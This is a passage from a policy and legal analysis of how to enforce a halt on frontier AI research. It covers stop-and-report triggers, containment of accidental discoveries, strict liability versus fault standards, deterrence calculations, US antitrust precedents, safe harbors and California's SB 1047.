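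HHS took these steps without establishing that any virus had passed the limit. It relied on the missing notebooks, the late report, the failure to notify NIH and EcoHealth's poor supervision of its partner. It called NIH's conclusion about the experiment "undisputed", although EcoHealth had disputed it in writing. A regulator can evidently punish a breach of a stop-and-report rule when the measurement is in doubt, but here the punishment did not stop the experiments.

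### Writing a trigger for AI experiments

EcoHealth's condition applied to a virus that already existed, so even full compliance could only have limited what researchers did with it next. In a staged AI experiment, the trigger can be set below the prohibited level, so the researcher has a chance to stop before reaching it. The rule's wording would still have to avoid the gaps in EcoHealth's condition.

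A clause for AI research might apply whenever a method's gain over the registered baseline, averaged over three seeds, exceeds 1.3x at any stage. The researcher would then have to halt all runs of the method within an hour and notify a named office within a day. These numbers are illustrative, but each specifies something the grant condition leaves open.

Averaging over seeds reduces false alarms. If a method's true gain is 1.2x and each measurement has an 11% error, a single run will show more than 1.3x about 22% of the time, and an average of three runs about 9% of the time. The clause has to fix the number of seeds in advance, because a researcher who dislikes the result could otherwise keep adding seeds until the average fell below 1.3x.

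The time limit for stopping has to be short because the experiments are short. Someone with a full day to halt could finish the 18-hour run at 1e21 FLOP and measure the crossing that the rule was supposed to prevent. Software could enforce the limit better than a person, who may be asleep when the third stage ends. The program that logs the run could compare each result with the trigger and block the next stage. As with signed logs, a researcher could still run the method elsewhere without the software.

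The clause should also put the duty on whoever sees the measurement first. EcoHealth owed the notice, but its partner in Wuhan ran the experiment and kept the notebooks. A laboratory that hires a contractor or rents a cluster could end up in the same position. It could avoid this by requiring its partners to keep copies of the logs with an independent service from the start, so that the evidence wouldn't be lost if a partner later refused to cooperate.

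The reviewing body needs deadlines too. It can't tell whether a missing report means that nothing happened or that the researcher is hiding a result. If researchers had to report every stage, including those with gains below 1.3x, the body would notice a missing report within hours and could suspend the project's access to monitored chips. This would mean a lot of paperwork, but software can file each number automatically.

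### Results with no stage at which to stop

A gain can appear without warning. In the late 1990s, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra tried to make a virus that would sterilise mice, which cause costly plagues in Australia. They used mousepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't harm people. One strain of mice resisted the treatment, so the team added a gene for interleukin-4, a chemical that boosts antibody production. They expected this to help the virus survive long enough to work.

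*Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) reports that the team injected ten mice on 21 January 1998. These mice could normally survive even the most lethal known strain of mousepox, but all ten were dead by the end of the month. The added gene had suppressed the cells that fight the virus. The researchers saw at once that the same change might make smallpox deadlier.

Two committees had reviewed the plan. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the researchers told them that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, because earlier mice had resisted mousepox so well. Neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment, and the experiment went ahead because everyone involved considered a lethal virus improbable. The possibility wasn't completely new, since Jackson later pointed to four earlier papers on poxviruses carrying the same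 gene.

A staged design might have helped a little. The team could have injected one mouse first and spared the other nine when it died. But they would have learned almost everything that mattered from that one death, because the discovery was that adding this gene to this kind of virus makes it lethal.

A duty to stop could have made a difference afterward. The team then tested the virus on vaccinated mice, and by November they knew that it killed about 60% of them. That was arguably the more dangerous finding, because vaccination is the main defence against smallpox. Under a stop-and-report rule, the researchers would have had to notify someone in January, and a reviewing body could have decided whether anyone should run the second test. They had no procedure to follow, and Cohen reports that they didn't know how to handle their findings. They published the results three years later in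 *Expression of Mouse Interleukin-4 by a Recombinant Ectromelia Virus* (Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues, 2001).

Some AI discoveries would also be complete as soon as the gain appeared. A new method might show a 1.6x gain in its first one-minute run. A researcher might reread old training logs and notice a better way to divide compute between model size and data, without running anything new. A better prompt for a finished model can work on the first attempt. The stop-and-report rule would then prevent only follow-up work, such as confirming the gain at a larger scale or combining it with other methods. Preventing that work still has some value, since many ideas that look good once turn out not to work.

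### Containing a discovery under Article IX

*Article IX* of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires each government to create or empower an agency to enforce the research restrictions. The agency must also set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. It then shares the reports with the international Research Controls division.

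This text places a duty on governments but doesn't specify most of the procedure. It doesn't set a deadline for researchers to report, define containment or establish whether someone who reports an accident is protected from punishment. Penalties must be proportionate to the severity of the violation, which might allow leniency but doesn't guarantee it.

A virus can be physically contained. Jackson's team worked behind key-card doors in a room with negative air pressure, and they could have destroyed every sample. Part of an AI discovery can be contained in a similar way. The agency could move the code, logs and trained models to a secure computer, delete other copies and record who opens the files. It could also check backups, shared folders and the team's AI assistants, which may have stored the method.

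After these steps, the people on the project still know the discovery, and if it is one line of code, they can probably all write it from memory. Containment then means keeping the number of people who know it small and discouraging them from using it or passing it on. Article IX suggests some tools for this, although it presents them as ways of verifying the research ban. International inspectors could interview people who have done restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, monitor their jobs and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

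The longer a method is kept secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose five people know the method and each independently has a 2% chance per year of revealing it. The chance that it stays secret for ten years is then about 36%.

0.98^(5 × 10) ≈ 0.36

If the report goes to 20 officials who are just as likely to leak it, the chance falls below 1%.

0.98^(25 × 10) ≈ 0.006

Article IX requires sharing reports with the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. This is risky if the reports explain how to reproduce the discovery, so the first report should leave out the method. It could give the size of the gain, the scale, and the number of people who know. One or two inspectors could then read the details at the laboratory.

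It is sometimes easier to keep secret which idea works than to keep the idea itself secret. Researchers have many ideas that might give 1.6x, and most of them fail, so the knowledge that a particular one works is worth protecting separately. If an automated system tests 200 variants in a batch, it could seal the results of any that pass the trigger and report only that one of them did. The researchers would know all 200 ideas but not which to pursue. This wouldn't work for a single experiment, because the researcher could infer from the halt that the gain was above 1.3x.

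Other laboratories may also find the method independently, especially if it is short and builds on published work. The reviewing body can't warn them away from it without revealing it. The draft agreement's approved-technique list avoids this problem in medium-sized runs because it already prohibits any method not on the list, without anyone having to name it. Smaller runs don't have this protection, so containment there may only delay the spread.

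All of this depends on the researcher reporting the gain. Researchers who report an accidental discovery can expect interviews, seized files and perhaps years of monitoring. They could avoid all of that by deleting the logs and keeping quiet, unless a colleague talked or an inspector found a copy.

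## Strict liability for the result

Under *strict liability*, anyone whose experiment produces a capability gain above 1.5x is liable, whatever they knew, intended or could have foreseen. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether a forecast was honest. A researcher who carefully forecast 1.1x and measured 1.6x faces the same penalty as one who hoped for 1.6x. The usual alternative is a *fault standard*, under which researchers are liable only if they intended the excess gain, knew of it or should have foreseen it.

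### Why ignore what the researcher knew

Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the gain, whereas a fault standard would be hard to apply to experiments. A prosecutor would have to prove what the researcher privately expected, and a written forecast can't show that. Asking what the researcher should have foreseen doesn't help much either. In the example of 1,000 planned experiments, a well-calibrated forecaster's best guess would exceed 1.5x for fewer than one of them, so the researchers behind nearly all 20 crossings could say that no competent person would have expected that result.

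A fault standard also rewards ignorance. A laboratory with good records of past experiments can forecast better than one that keeps no records. It is therefore more likely to be found at fault when an experiment crosses the threshold. Under strict liability both pay the same fine, and the laboratory with records benefits from them because it can avoid some of the risky experiments.

A team could still avoid liability by adopting a new training method without running the baseline, because nobody would then have measured a gain. To prevent this, the law would have to let the reviewing body make the measurement itself. Rerunning a small experiment takes few resources, but more people would learn the method.

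The strongest argument for strict liability is that it makes careful forecasting profitable for the people best able to do it. Suppose the fine for a crossing is $5 million and the authorities detect half of all crossings, so a crossing costs the laboratory $2.5 million on average. (These figures, like the other values, fines and detection rates in the worked examples below, are illustrative.) In the earlier example, a flagged plan had an 8.7% chance of crossing, compared with 0.7% for an unflagged plan.

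Flagged plan: 14 ÷ 161 × $2.5 million ≈ $217,000

Unflagged plan: 6 ÷ 839 × $2.5 million ≈ $18,000

If each experiment is worth $60,000 to the laboratory, and a crossing brings no extra benefit, the laboratory will drop the 161 flagged plans and run the other 839. That prevents 14 of the 20 crossings, as many as a reviewing body could prevent by refusing every flagged plan, without officials having to read the plans. The laboratory gives up research worth $9.7 million to avoid $35 million in expected fines, so it would pay up to about $25 million for the forecast.

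Strict liability also gives laboratories a reason to run fewer experiments, because each one adds to their expected fines. Under a fault standard, a laboratory that takes reasonable care owes nothing, however many experiments it runs. This difference matters more as AI agents make it easier to run large numbers of experiments.

### Liability for dangerous capabilities

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), corporate lawyer Katalina Hernández criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define it as whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argues that a rule that depends on extinction can't take effect in time, and that nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants lawmakers to prohibit the capabilities that would make extinction possible and attach strict liability to them. She offers autonomous replication, acquiring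 resources at scale and systematic deception as illustrations.

A limit on an experiment's gain is a fixed number, so it is closer to the precise thresholds she recommends. It isn't defined by outcome in her sense, because a gain of 1.6x would normally come well before any catastrophe. But the timing problem she describes still arises, at an earlier stage. Developers find out whether a model can copy itself to other computers, or deceive people systematically, by training and testing it. Strict liability for a dangerous capability would therefore also penalise developers for capabilities they didn't expect.

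The delay is a smaller problem for her proposal than for a rule about research. A developer who discovers a forbidden capability can delete the model, provided it hasn't already copied itself elsewhere, but if the discovery is a forbidden training method, everyone who worked on it will still remember it.

Most of Hernández's precedents also involve facts that people can check beforehand. Under EU data-protection law, a regulator can fine a company for inadequate security even if no breach has occurred, but the company can inspect its own security. She also cites US export controls, under which she says supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent. An exporter can look up whether the software needs a licence. She admires the precision of nuclear limits such as 8 kg of plutonium, which people can weigh. European product liability is the closest match to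 crossing a threshold by surprise, since a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible care. But the manufacturer has to compensate the people the product harmed, which is easier to justify than punishment.

Hernández doubts that fines would be enough. She expects an AGI ban to follow the model of the EU's AI Act, which relies mainly on fines after the event. The Act bans the sale and use of certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but doesn't ban building them. She compares companies' likely response to tax avoidance, in which they stay just within the wording of the law while defeating much of its purpose. In a reply to a reader, she adds that data-protection specialists in Europe commonly conclude that large companies weigh the fine against the profit from breaking the rule.

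She therefore wants very precise definitions, but a lawyer working in Tokyo disputed this in the comments on Hernández's article. The lawyer said that Japan's tax authority deters avoidance better than its Western counterparts because it leaves unclear exactly what is allowed. It decides for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law, and companies can't rely on its published guidance if they exploit a loophole in bad faith. Hernández replied that companies might move their most dangerous projects abroad under such a regime.

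If the Japanese approach works, it is because a company knows what its tax scheme is designed to do and can choose a less aggressive one. Someone testing a new optimizer can't tell how close the experiment will come to the limit, even if the limit is clear. Making the limit ambiguous would frighten that person more without showing them what to avoid.

### What a fine deters

The effect of a fine depends on what the researcher stands to gain. Let *p* be the chance of a crossing, *q* the chance that the authorities detect it and *F* the fine. Let *v* be the value of the experiment apart from any crossing, and *B* the extra value of a crossing to the researcher. Someone who cares only about expected money will run the experiment if

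v + pB > pqF

With a 2% chance of crossing, 50% detection and a $5 million fine, the right-hand side is $50,000.

0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million = $50,000

That is about 400 times the cost of the typical experiment in Wang and colleagues' records. Suppose a university group plans a study worth $30,000 to it and would gain nothing from a crossing because it couldn't publish it. The group will drop the study. If a good forecast left the study unflagged, the expected penalty would fall to $18,000 and the study could go ahead. But university groups are less likely than large laboratories to have the records needed for such a forecast.

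A laboratory that values a crossing at $20 million will run the same experiment, because the chance of a crossing is worth $400,000 to it.

0.02 × $20 million = $400,000

Better forecasting makes this worse. The laboratory expects to profit from each crossing even after the fine, so it will first run the plans that the forecaster flags. To remove the profit, the fine would have to exceed *B* ÷ *q*, which doesn't depend on the chance of a crossing.

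$20 million ÷ 0.5 = $40 million

At $40 million, though, the expected penalty for the $30,000 university study would rise to $400,000, so no single fine suits both universities and large laboratories. Legislators could tie the fine to a company's revenue or to the estimated value of the method, which would bring a large laboratory's penalty closer to what it could gain.

Raising a fine beyond what someone can pay has no further effect. A start-up with $200,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so if it has a 1% chance of losing everything, its expected penalty is $2,000.

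0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000

| | Value of the study | Extra value of a crossing | Expected penalty with a $5 million fine | Runs the study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group that can pay | $30,000 | None | $50,000 | No |
| Start-up with $200,000 | $30,000 | None | $2,000 | Yes |
| Large laboratory | $30,000 | $20 million | $50,000 | Yes |

In this example, the fine stops only the group that has no use for a crossing and enough money to worry about one.

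Economists call defendants like the start-up *judgment-proof*. One remedy is to penalise the risky experiment itself instead of its result. If the authorities detect half of all unauthorised experiments, a $100,000 penalty for each one they detect has the same expected cost as a $5 million fine for a crossing, and the start-up can afford the penalty.

0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000

Officials could also act before anyone had made a discovery. But to set that penalty correctly, they would have to know beforehand that the chance of a crossing was 2%. If they assumed 2% for every plan, the penalty would be nearly three times the right amount for an unflagged plan and less than a quarter of it for a flagged one. Officials don't need a forecast to fine a laboratory for the result, because the laboratory has to make its own.

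Another remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer would charge at least $50,000 to cover the example experiment and would probably offer lower premiums to laboratories that shared their records. But an insured laboratory has less reason to avoid a crossing, and an insurer new to the business would have little data for setting premiums.

Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. The assumed 50% detection rate may be too high, because many useful experiments need only a few chips, which inspectors may never find. If the authorities detected only 10% of crossings, the expected penalty would be $10,000, and even the university group would run its study.

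Scher suggests paying whistleblowers so that more violations are detected. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, an informant would receive $500,000 to $1.5 million from a $5 million fine. Strict liability makes an informant's task easier because a log showing the gain is enough, and nobody has to prove what the team expected.

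### The incentive to hide a crossing

Strict liability discourages researchers from following the stop-and-report rule. A researcher who reports a surprise crossing pays $5 million for certain. One who deletes the logs pays only if the authorities find out, so concealment costs $2.5 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the law would need an extra penalty of more than $5 million for concealment.

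0.5 × ($5 million + $5 million) = $5 million

A laboratory that values the method at $20 million has more to gain by hiding it. If the authorities seize the method whenever they detect it, the laboratory has a 50% chance of keeping it, so the extra penalty would have to exceed $25 million.

0.5 × ($5 million + $25 million) − 0.5 × $20 million = $5 million

The law could instead lower the fine for researchers who report promptly, or waive it for those who can show their forecast was honest. Either change would encourage reporting, but liability would then depend on their conduct as well as the result.

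### Errors in measuring the gain

A court may also penalise researchers when the true gain is below the threshold, because even after a run the gain can only be estimated. Suppose each measurement has the same 11% error as in the earlier examples, and the court relies on either one run or the average of three.

| True gain | Chance that one run exceeds 1.5x | Chance that the average of three does |
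|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 9% | 1% |
| 1.4x | 25% | 13% |
| 1.6x | 73% | 86% |

If the court relies on one run, a researcher whose method truly gains 1.6x will escape liability about a quarter of the time, which weakens deterrence. A researcher whose method gains 1.4x has a reason to be more cautious than the law requires. If the average penalty for crossing the limit is $2.5 million, this researcher's expected penalty is about $625,000. Leaving out part of the method to bring its gain down to 1.3x would cut that to about $225,000, saving $400,000, even though the full method was lawful.

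Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the error. If the error is modest, a little caution removes most of the risk of a penalty, so people tend to be too careful. If it is very large, caution barely changes that risk, and people may not bother with it. Without an agreed baseline and tuning procedure, the error could be very large, as the conflicting measurements of Muon show.

Under a fault standard, researchers would also have to guess whether a court would consider a 2% or a 5% risk of crossing the threshold reasonable. They would learn the answer only as judges decided cases, and different judges might choose different figures. Under strict liability, the threshold is at least a published number, and researchers can average more runs to see more clearly which side of it a method falls on.

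### Criminal punishment in American law

American antitrust law raises a similar question, because it prohibits some business practices for their effects on competition, which can be hard to predict. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), prosecutors charged the president and chairman of a Georgia-based turpentine company, among others, with conspiring to restrain and monopolise trade. The U.S. Supreme Court held that uncertainty about what the Sherman Act prohibited did not make its criminal provisions unconstitutional. Justice Holmes wrote for the Court that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating "some matter of degree" as a jury will later see it. The Court still reversed the judgment because of an error in the jury instructions.

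*Nash* concerned what lawyers now call *vagueness*. US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, and Canadian courts can also strike down laws that are too vague. A rule with a 1.5x threshold and an agreed baseline and benchmark would probably survive such a challenge because its wording is clear. Article VIII's phrase "dramatically reduce" would be easier to challenge, though *Nash* suggests that a law can be valid even if it depends on a question of degree.

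Clear wording doesn't help a researcher who can't know the gain in advance. The turpentine traders in *Nash* knew what agreements they were making and had to judge whether a jury would think those agreements went too far, while a researcher planning an experiment has to guess a number that nobody knows yet. *Nash* supports punishing people who misjudge how the law applies to their conduct, but gives less support for punishing people who mispredict a scientific result.

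The U.S. Supreme Court dealt more directly with liability for effects in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978). Several manufacturers of gypsum board, a wall-building material, had been phoning each other to check what prices they were offering particular customers. They said they did this to comply with a law on price discrimination and to prevent fraud by customers. The trial judge told the jury that if the calls had fixed or stabilised prices, the law presumed that the companies had intended that effect, and the jury convicted them.

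An appeals court overturned the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It held that a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act requires proof of the defendants' state of mind as well as an effect on prices. The Court worried that businesspeople would avoid useful, lawful conduct near the legal limit if an honest mistake could make them criminals. It quoted a 1955 report in which an official committee warned that the market effects of business plans are "only imprecisely predictable" and recommended criminal charges only for flagrant offences under clear law. The effects of AI experiments are similarly hard to predict.

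*Gypsum* doesn't rule out strict liability for research. The Court was interpreting one statute, and it acknowledged that strict-liability crimes aren't always unconstitutional. It had accepted some before, including in a 1922 case about a doctor who prescribed large quantities of heroin, morphine and cocaine to one person. But it said that a court needs much more than a statute that doesn't mention intent before it can treat a crime as strict liability. A statute that simply prohibited any experiment with a gain above 1.5x probably wouldn't be enough. Congress would have to state clearly that intent doesn't matter.

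The U.S. Supreme Court also explained that the public benefits when food producers take excessive care to avoid selling contaminated products, but may lose when companies are too afraid of antitrust law to compete or exchange useful information. Supporters of a halt would probably compare AI research to food production, since an abandoned experiment can't produce a crossing. But the draft agreement exempts some applied work, such as drug discovery, and the antitrust comparison fits those projects better.

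The severity of the punishment also counted against strict liability in *Gypsum*. At the time, an individual who violated the Sherman Act faced up to three years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and a company faced a fine of up to $1 million. Strict liability for a crossing would be easier to defend if the penalty were light, but a light penalty would do little to deter a laboratory that expects to make millions from the crossing.

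The Court left a different rule in place for civil cases, where the government can prove an antitrust violation by showing either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. By analogy, imposing a civil fine on a researcher for a crossing, regardless of intent, would depart much less from existing American law than imposing a prison sentence.

Criminal law could still apply to people who know that their experiment will probably cross the threshold. Under *Gypsum*, someone who acts with knowledge of the probable consequences can have criminal intent without wanting them. Even a flagged plan in the example has only an 8.7% chance of crossing the threshold, so few first experiments would meet this test. Repeating an experiment after measuring 1.6x would probably meet it.

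### Companies and individual researchers

Strict liability is easier for a large organisation to bear than for one person. Suppose an honest research group runs 200 experiments in a year, each with a 2% chance of crossing. As in the earlier calculation for pre-registration, the group should expect four crossings and has a 98% chance of at least one. If each crossing has a 50% chance of being detected, the authorities have about an 87% chance of catching at least one.

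1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)^200 = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

The group would pay $10 million in fines in an average year. A wealthy company could treat this as a predictable expense, as Hernández fears, but the fine would at least discourage experiments that weren't worth $50,000. The same bill could force a small institute to close. In both cases, the only offense would be carrying out research that would have been lawful if the measured gain had been smaller.

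If liability is personal and 20 researchers each lead ten of the 200 experiments, each researcher has a nearly one in ten chance of a detected crossing within the year.

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10

Over ten years at the same rate, the chance rises to about 63%.

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If a detected crossing meant prison, a careful scientist could expect to be convicted at some point in an ordinary career. Most would leave the field or stick to work that couldn't produce a large gain. They would have little reason to stay and improve their forecasts, because the forecasts in the example still miss six of the 20 crossings. A researcher who ran only unflagged experiments, ten a year for ten years, would still face about a 30% chance of a detected crossing.

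1 − (1 − 0.5 × 6 ÷ 839)^100 ≈ 0.30

Fining only the company avoids this and makes managers less likely to shift the blame. One commenter on Hernández's article observes that a company can officially forbid something while rewarding employees who do it. Under a crossing rule, a laboratory could tell its staff to stay below 1.5x but promote the people with the largest gains. If the company pays for every crossing, its official policy doesn't protect it. But fines on companies don't work when the company has no money, and the founders of a failing start-up might accept the risk because they have little left to lose. Criminal penalties for individuals would reach those founders, as long as prosecutors could prove knowledge.

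A workable rule would make companies strictly liable for civil fines and limit criminal charges to individuals who act knowingly. Those charges could cover falsifying a forecast, hiding a result, running an experiment after a refusal or using a method already known to exceed the threshold. This would weaken deterrence somewhat, because a researcher who suspects a large gain but avoids learning more could escape criminal charges. The company would still be fined if the gain exceeded the threshold, so its managers would have a reason to stop researchers from doing this.

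Supporters of a strict halt might accept the harsher version because it would stop more research. The draft agreement doesn't set penalties, but Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison. He informally estimates that criminalisation would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, taking into account social stigma and lost investment as well as the penalties. He stresses that this depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

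If crossings fell in proportion, the 20 a year in the example would drop to between 0.2 and 2. They might fall by less, because the people who continued would not be a random sample. A careful researcher facing a 10% annual risk of prosecution will leave sooner than someone who is ideologically committed to the work or someone who expects a government to protect a secret project. Scher treats the last two groups as serious threats to a halt. Criminal liability would still reduce the pool of skilled people available to them, but people who did not intend to report their findings would run a disproportionate share of the remaining experiments.

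## Safe harbors for good-faith estimates

A *safe harbor* is a set of conditions that, if met, protect a researcher from punishment for a surprise crossing. Legislators might add one to strict liability because strict liability punishes careful people for bad luck and gives researchers a reason to hide crossings rather than report them. In the example of 1,000 planned experiments, the safe harbor would be meant for the researchers behind the six crossings that the forecaster didn't flag, who could then report the result and keep working. It is hard to write conditions that an honest researcher can meet and a dishonest one can't.

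### Five conditions and how to fake them

A safe harbor should require that the researcher honestly believed the gain would stay below the threshold, had a reasonable basis for that belief, and recorded it before the run. If the gain crosses the threshold, the researcher should report the crossing promptly and not reuse or disclose the method.

Investigators can't observe whether a researcher honestly believed an estimate, so they would have to infer it from what the researcher said and did elsewhere. If a start-up officially forecasts a gain of 1.1x while telling investors that the same method will halve the cost of training, it can't honestly believe both. Reserving a large cluster for follow-up runs before the first result arrives would also look suspicious. But a researcher who knows what investigators look for can avoid putting high expectations in writing and wait to reserve computing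 time.

A reasonable basis is easier to inspect because it consists of documents, such as results from similar experiments, published papers and forecasts by colleagues or a language model. But the researcher chooses which documents to show, and could leave out an encouraging pilot run, or ask a language model for 20 forecasts and keep the lowest. Signed logs would expose both tricks, but only if the researcher did the work on logged computers.

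A time-stamped record proves when the researcher wrote the forecast, and each run is limited to one record, as in pre-registration. The record could still be misleading if the researcher had already tried the method on unmonitored chips.

The reviewing body can check that a report was prompt by comparing its timestamp with the log entry where the gain first exceeded 1.5x. The easiest excuse for a late report is that the result looked like a bug and took a week to check. Honest researchers also delay for this reason, since many surprising results are bugs. The deadline should therefore run from the first measurement above the threshold, even if the researchers doubt it. Some reports will then be false alarms, because a single run can overstate the gain, and researchers should not be penalized for them.

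The hardest thing to prove is that the researcher hasn't used the method again. Inspectors could search the team's later training code for it, but a researcher can benefit from a discovery without copying any code. Someone who knows that a particular change to an optimizer gave a 1.6x gain might try a close variant and register it as a new idea. The law could presume that any similar method from the same team within three years (an illustrative period) came from the reported discovery, unless the team showed otherwise. This would sometimes penalise a team that found the similar method independently. The law would also have to specify whose breach ends the protection. If a former employee uses the method at another company, it makes sense to withdraw that person's protection but not that of colleagues who kept their promise.

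### Whose estimate counts

Almost any researcher, even one with a flagged plan, could honestly say they expected a gain below the threshold. A safe harbor based on that expectation would cover nearly all 20 crossings, so the rule would have little effect. The safe harbor must instead depend on the probability of a crossing. With a limit of 1% (again illustrative), the average unflagged plan (0.7%) would qualify, but the average flagged plan (8.7%) would not.

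Lawmakers must then choose which probability to compare with the limit. A *subjective* test uses what the researcher believed, an *objective* test uses what a competent researcher would have believed, and a *numerical* test uses the figure the researcher wrote down. In the table, the dishonest researcher has seen a promising pilot run that nobody else knows about.

| Researcher | Believed | Wrote | Competent colleague's estimate | Subjective test | Objective test | Numerical test |
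|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Overconfident | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Dishonest | 30% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Nervous | 5% | 5% | 0.5% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The subjective test is in principle the fairest to individuals, but it depends on what the researcher believed, which investigators can't observe. Dishonest researchers would therefore often pass it too. It also favours people who are bad at forecasting, because an overconfident researcher sincerely believes their low estimate.

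An objective test asks what a reasonable colleague would have estimated, so a court need not determine what the researcher believed. The court would rely on expert testimony instead, but experts forecast results poorly, so each side could probably find a respectable witness. The result also depends on what the court assumes the colleague knew. If it assumes the colleague had seen a pilot run that the researcher kept secret, the dishonest researcher fails the test, but only if someone finds out about the pilot.

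The numerical test is the easiest to apply, since anyone can read the record and compare two numbers. But a researcher can pass by writing 0.5% without believing it, and a nervous researcher who candidly records a higher estimate loses protection. The main way to check for false estimates is to compare a laboratory's forecasts with its results statistically, which can't settle an individual case.

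Legislators could require a researcher to pass all three tests, in which case only the careful researcher in the table would qualify. The nervous researcher could avoid losing out by getting a second opinion before the run and lowering the estimate if that opinion was persuasive.

### California's good-faith clause

The nearest AI precedent is California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP and models of similar performance. It required a developer to determine, before training such a model, whether the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a *hazardous capability*, such as enabling a biological attack with mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure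 that caused at least $500 million in damage.

A developer who could rule out this possibility certified that under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's other duties. Other developers had to protect the model from theft, make sure they could shut it down and follow a written safety protocol. In both cases, the developer had to judge a model before it existed, much as a researcher under an effect-based rule must estimate a capability gain in advance.

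The February text did not protect honest mistakes. It contained only an objective test, under which a determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several expert bodies, had identified it by the time the developer released the model. This test would be unfair under a research halt, because laboratories would have to keep their most important findings secret from each other. The penalty for a first violation was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, so up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million.

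An analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) shows that the version of 20 March added a good-faith clause. A developer that made a "good faith error" would count as compliant if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, within 30 days of completing training, and stopped operating the model until it had taken the precautions required of other developers.

The foreseeability test stayed in the bill, so it was unclear what would happen to a developer who was honest but careless. One provision treated a developer who acted in good faith as compliant, but another gave no relief from the developer's duties if its determination was unreasonable. The California Legislature's text of 8 April still contained both provisions. The version of 16 April, now titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), resolved the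 conflict in the developer's favour. It added that a determination resulting from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer reported the error promptly, which made the test subjective for developers who did so.

The April version also renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. On 5 June, the California Legislature relaxed the standard, requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. It specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

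The clause came close to meeting the five conditions above. The sworn certificate recorded the developer's judgement and its basis before training, and the developer had to report a mistake and stop using the model. But the 30 days ran from the end of training, not from the discovery of the error. A developer who found the dangerous capability on the first day could wait four weeks to report it, while one who found it on day 40 had no protection under the clause, however quickly it reported. The same bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it. That rule would suit research better, because a laboratory could repeat an 18-hour experiment 40 times in 30 days. Ceasing operation is also less effective for a training method than for a model, because people remember the method, whereas a developer can make a model safer before switching it on again.

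Critics attacked the exemption that contained the clause. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers had to train a model to find out what it could do, but couldn't train it until they had decided it was safe. It called this a "perpetual catch-22", which was an exaggeration because developers without an exemption could still train if they took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. But the Chamber was right that the exemption required developers to judge a model's safety before the best evidence was available.

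On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the Chamber's objection in its analysis of the bill and proposed removing the exemption. It also saw little sense in completely exempting some covered models from a bill that assumed they were all inherently risky. Under its amendments, every developer of a covered model would need a safety plan before training the model and a risk assessment before using or releasing it. Removing the exemption also removed the good-faith clause. LegiScan (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June.

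California could remove the forecast because it was mainly concerned with what people would do with a finished model. Developers could train the model, test it and then decide whether to release it. An effect-based research rule can't leave the assessment until testing, because the test itself produces the knowledge the rule is supposed to prevent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to LexBlog. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains that a statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so developers must pass both a subjective and an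 objective test. Both tests are easier to require of a company's statements than of a research forecast, because the company can check its evidence first.

### When reporting pays

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) give two reasons to build self-reporting into law enforcement. Authorities save resources because they don't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The penalty for reporting has to be low enough that people prefer it to the risk of getting caught.

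In the strict liability example, the chance of detection is 50% and the fine is $5 million, so hiding a crossing costs $2.5 million on average. If a safe harbor removes the fine for researchers who report, a researcher who cares only about expected cost will report as long as doing so costs no more than $2.5 million, including lost work, interviews and later monitoring. If the authorities detect only 10% of crossings, this limit falls to $500,000. For a start-up with only $200,000 to lose and a 50% chance of detection, the limit is $100,000.

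A researcher who reports also risks failing one of the conditions after admitting the crossing. Let *r* be the chance that the reviewing body rejects the claim to protection, *q* the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *C* the other costs of reporting. Reporting pays if

rF + C ≤ qF

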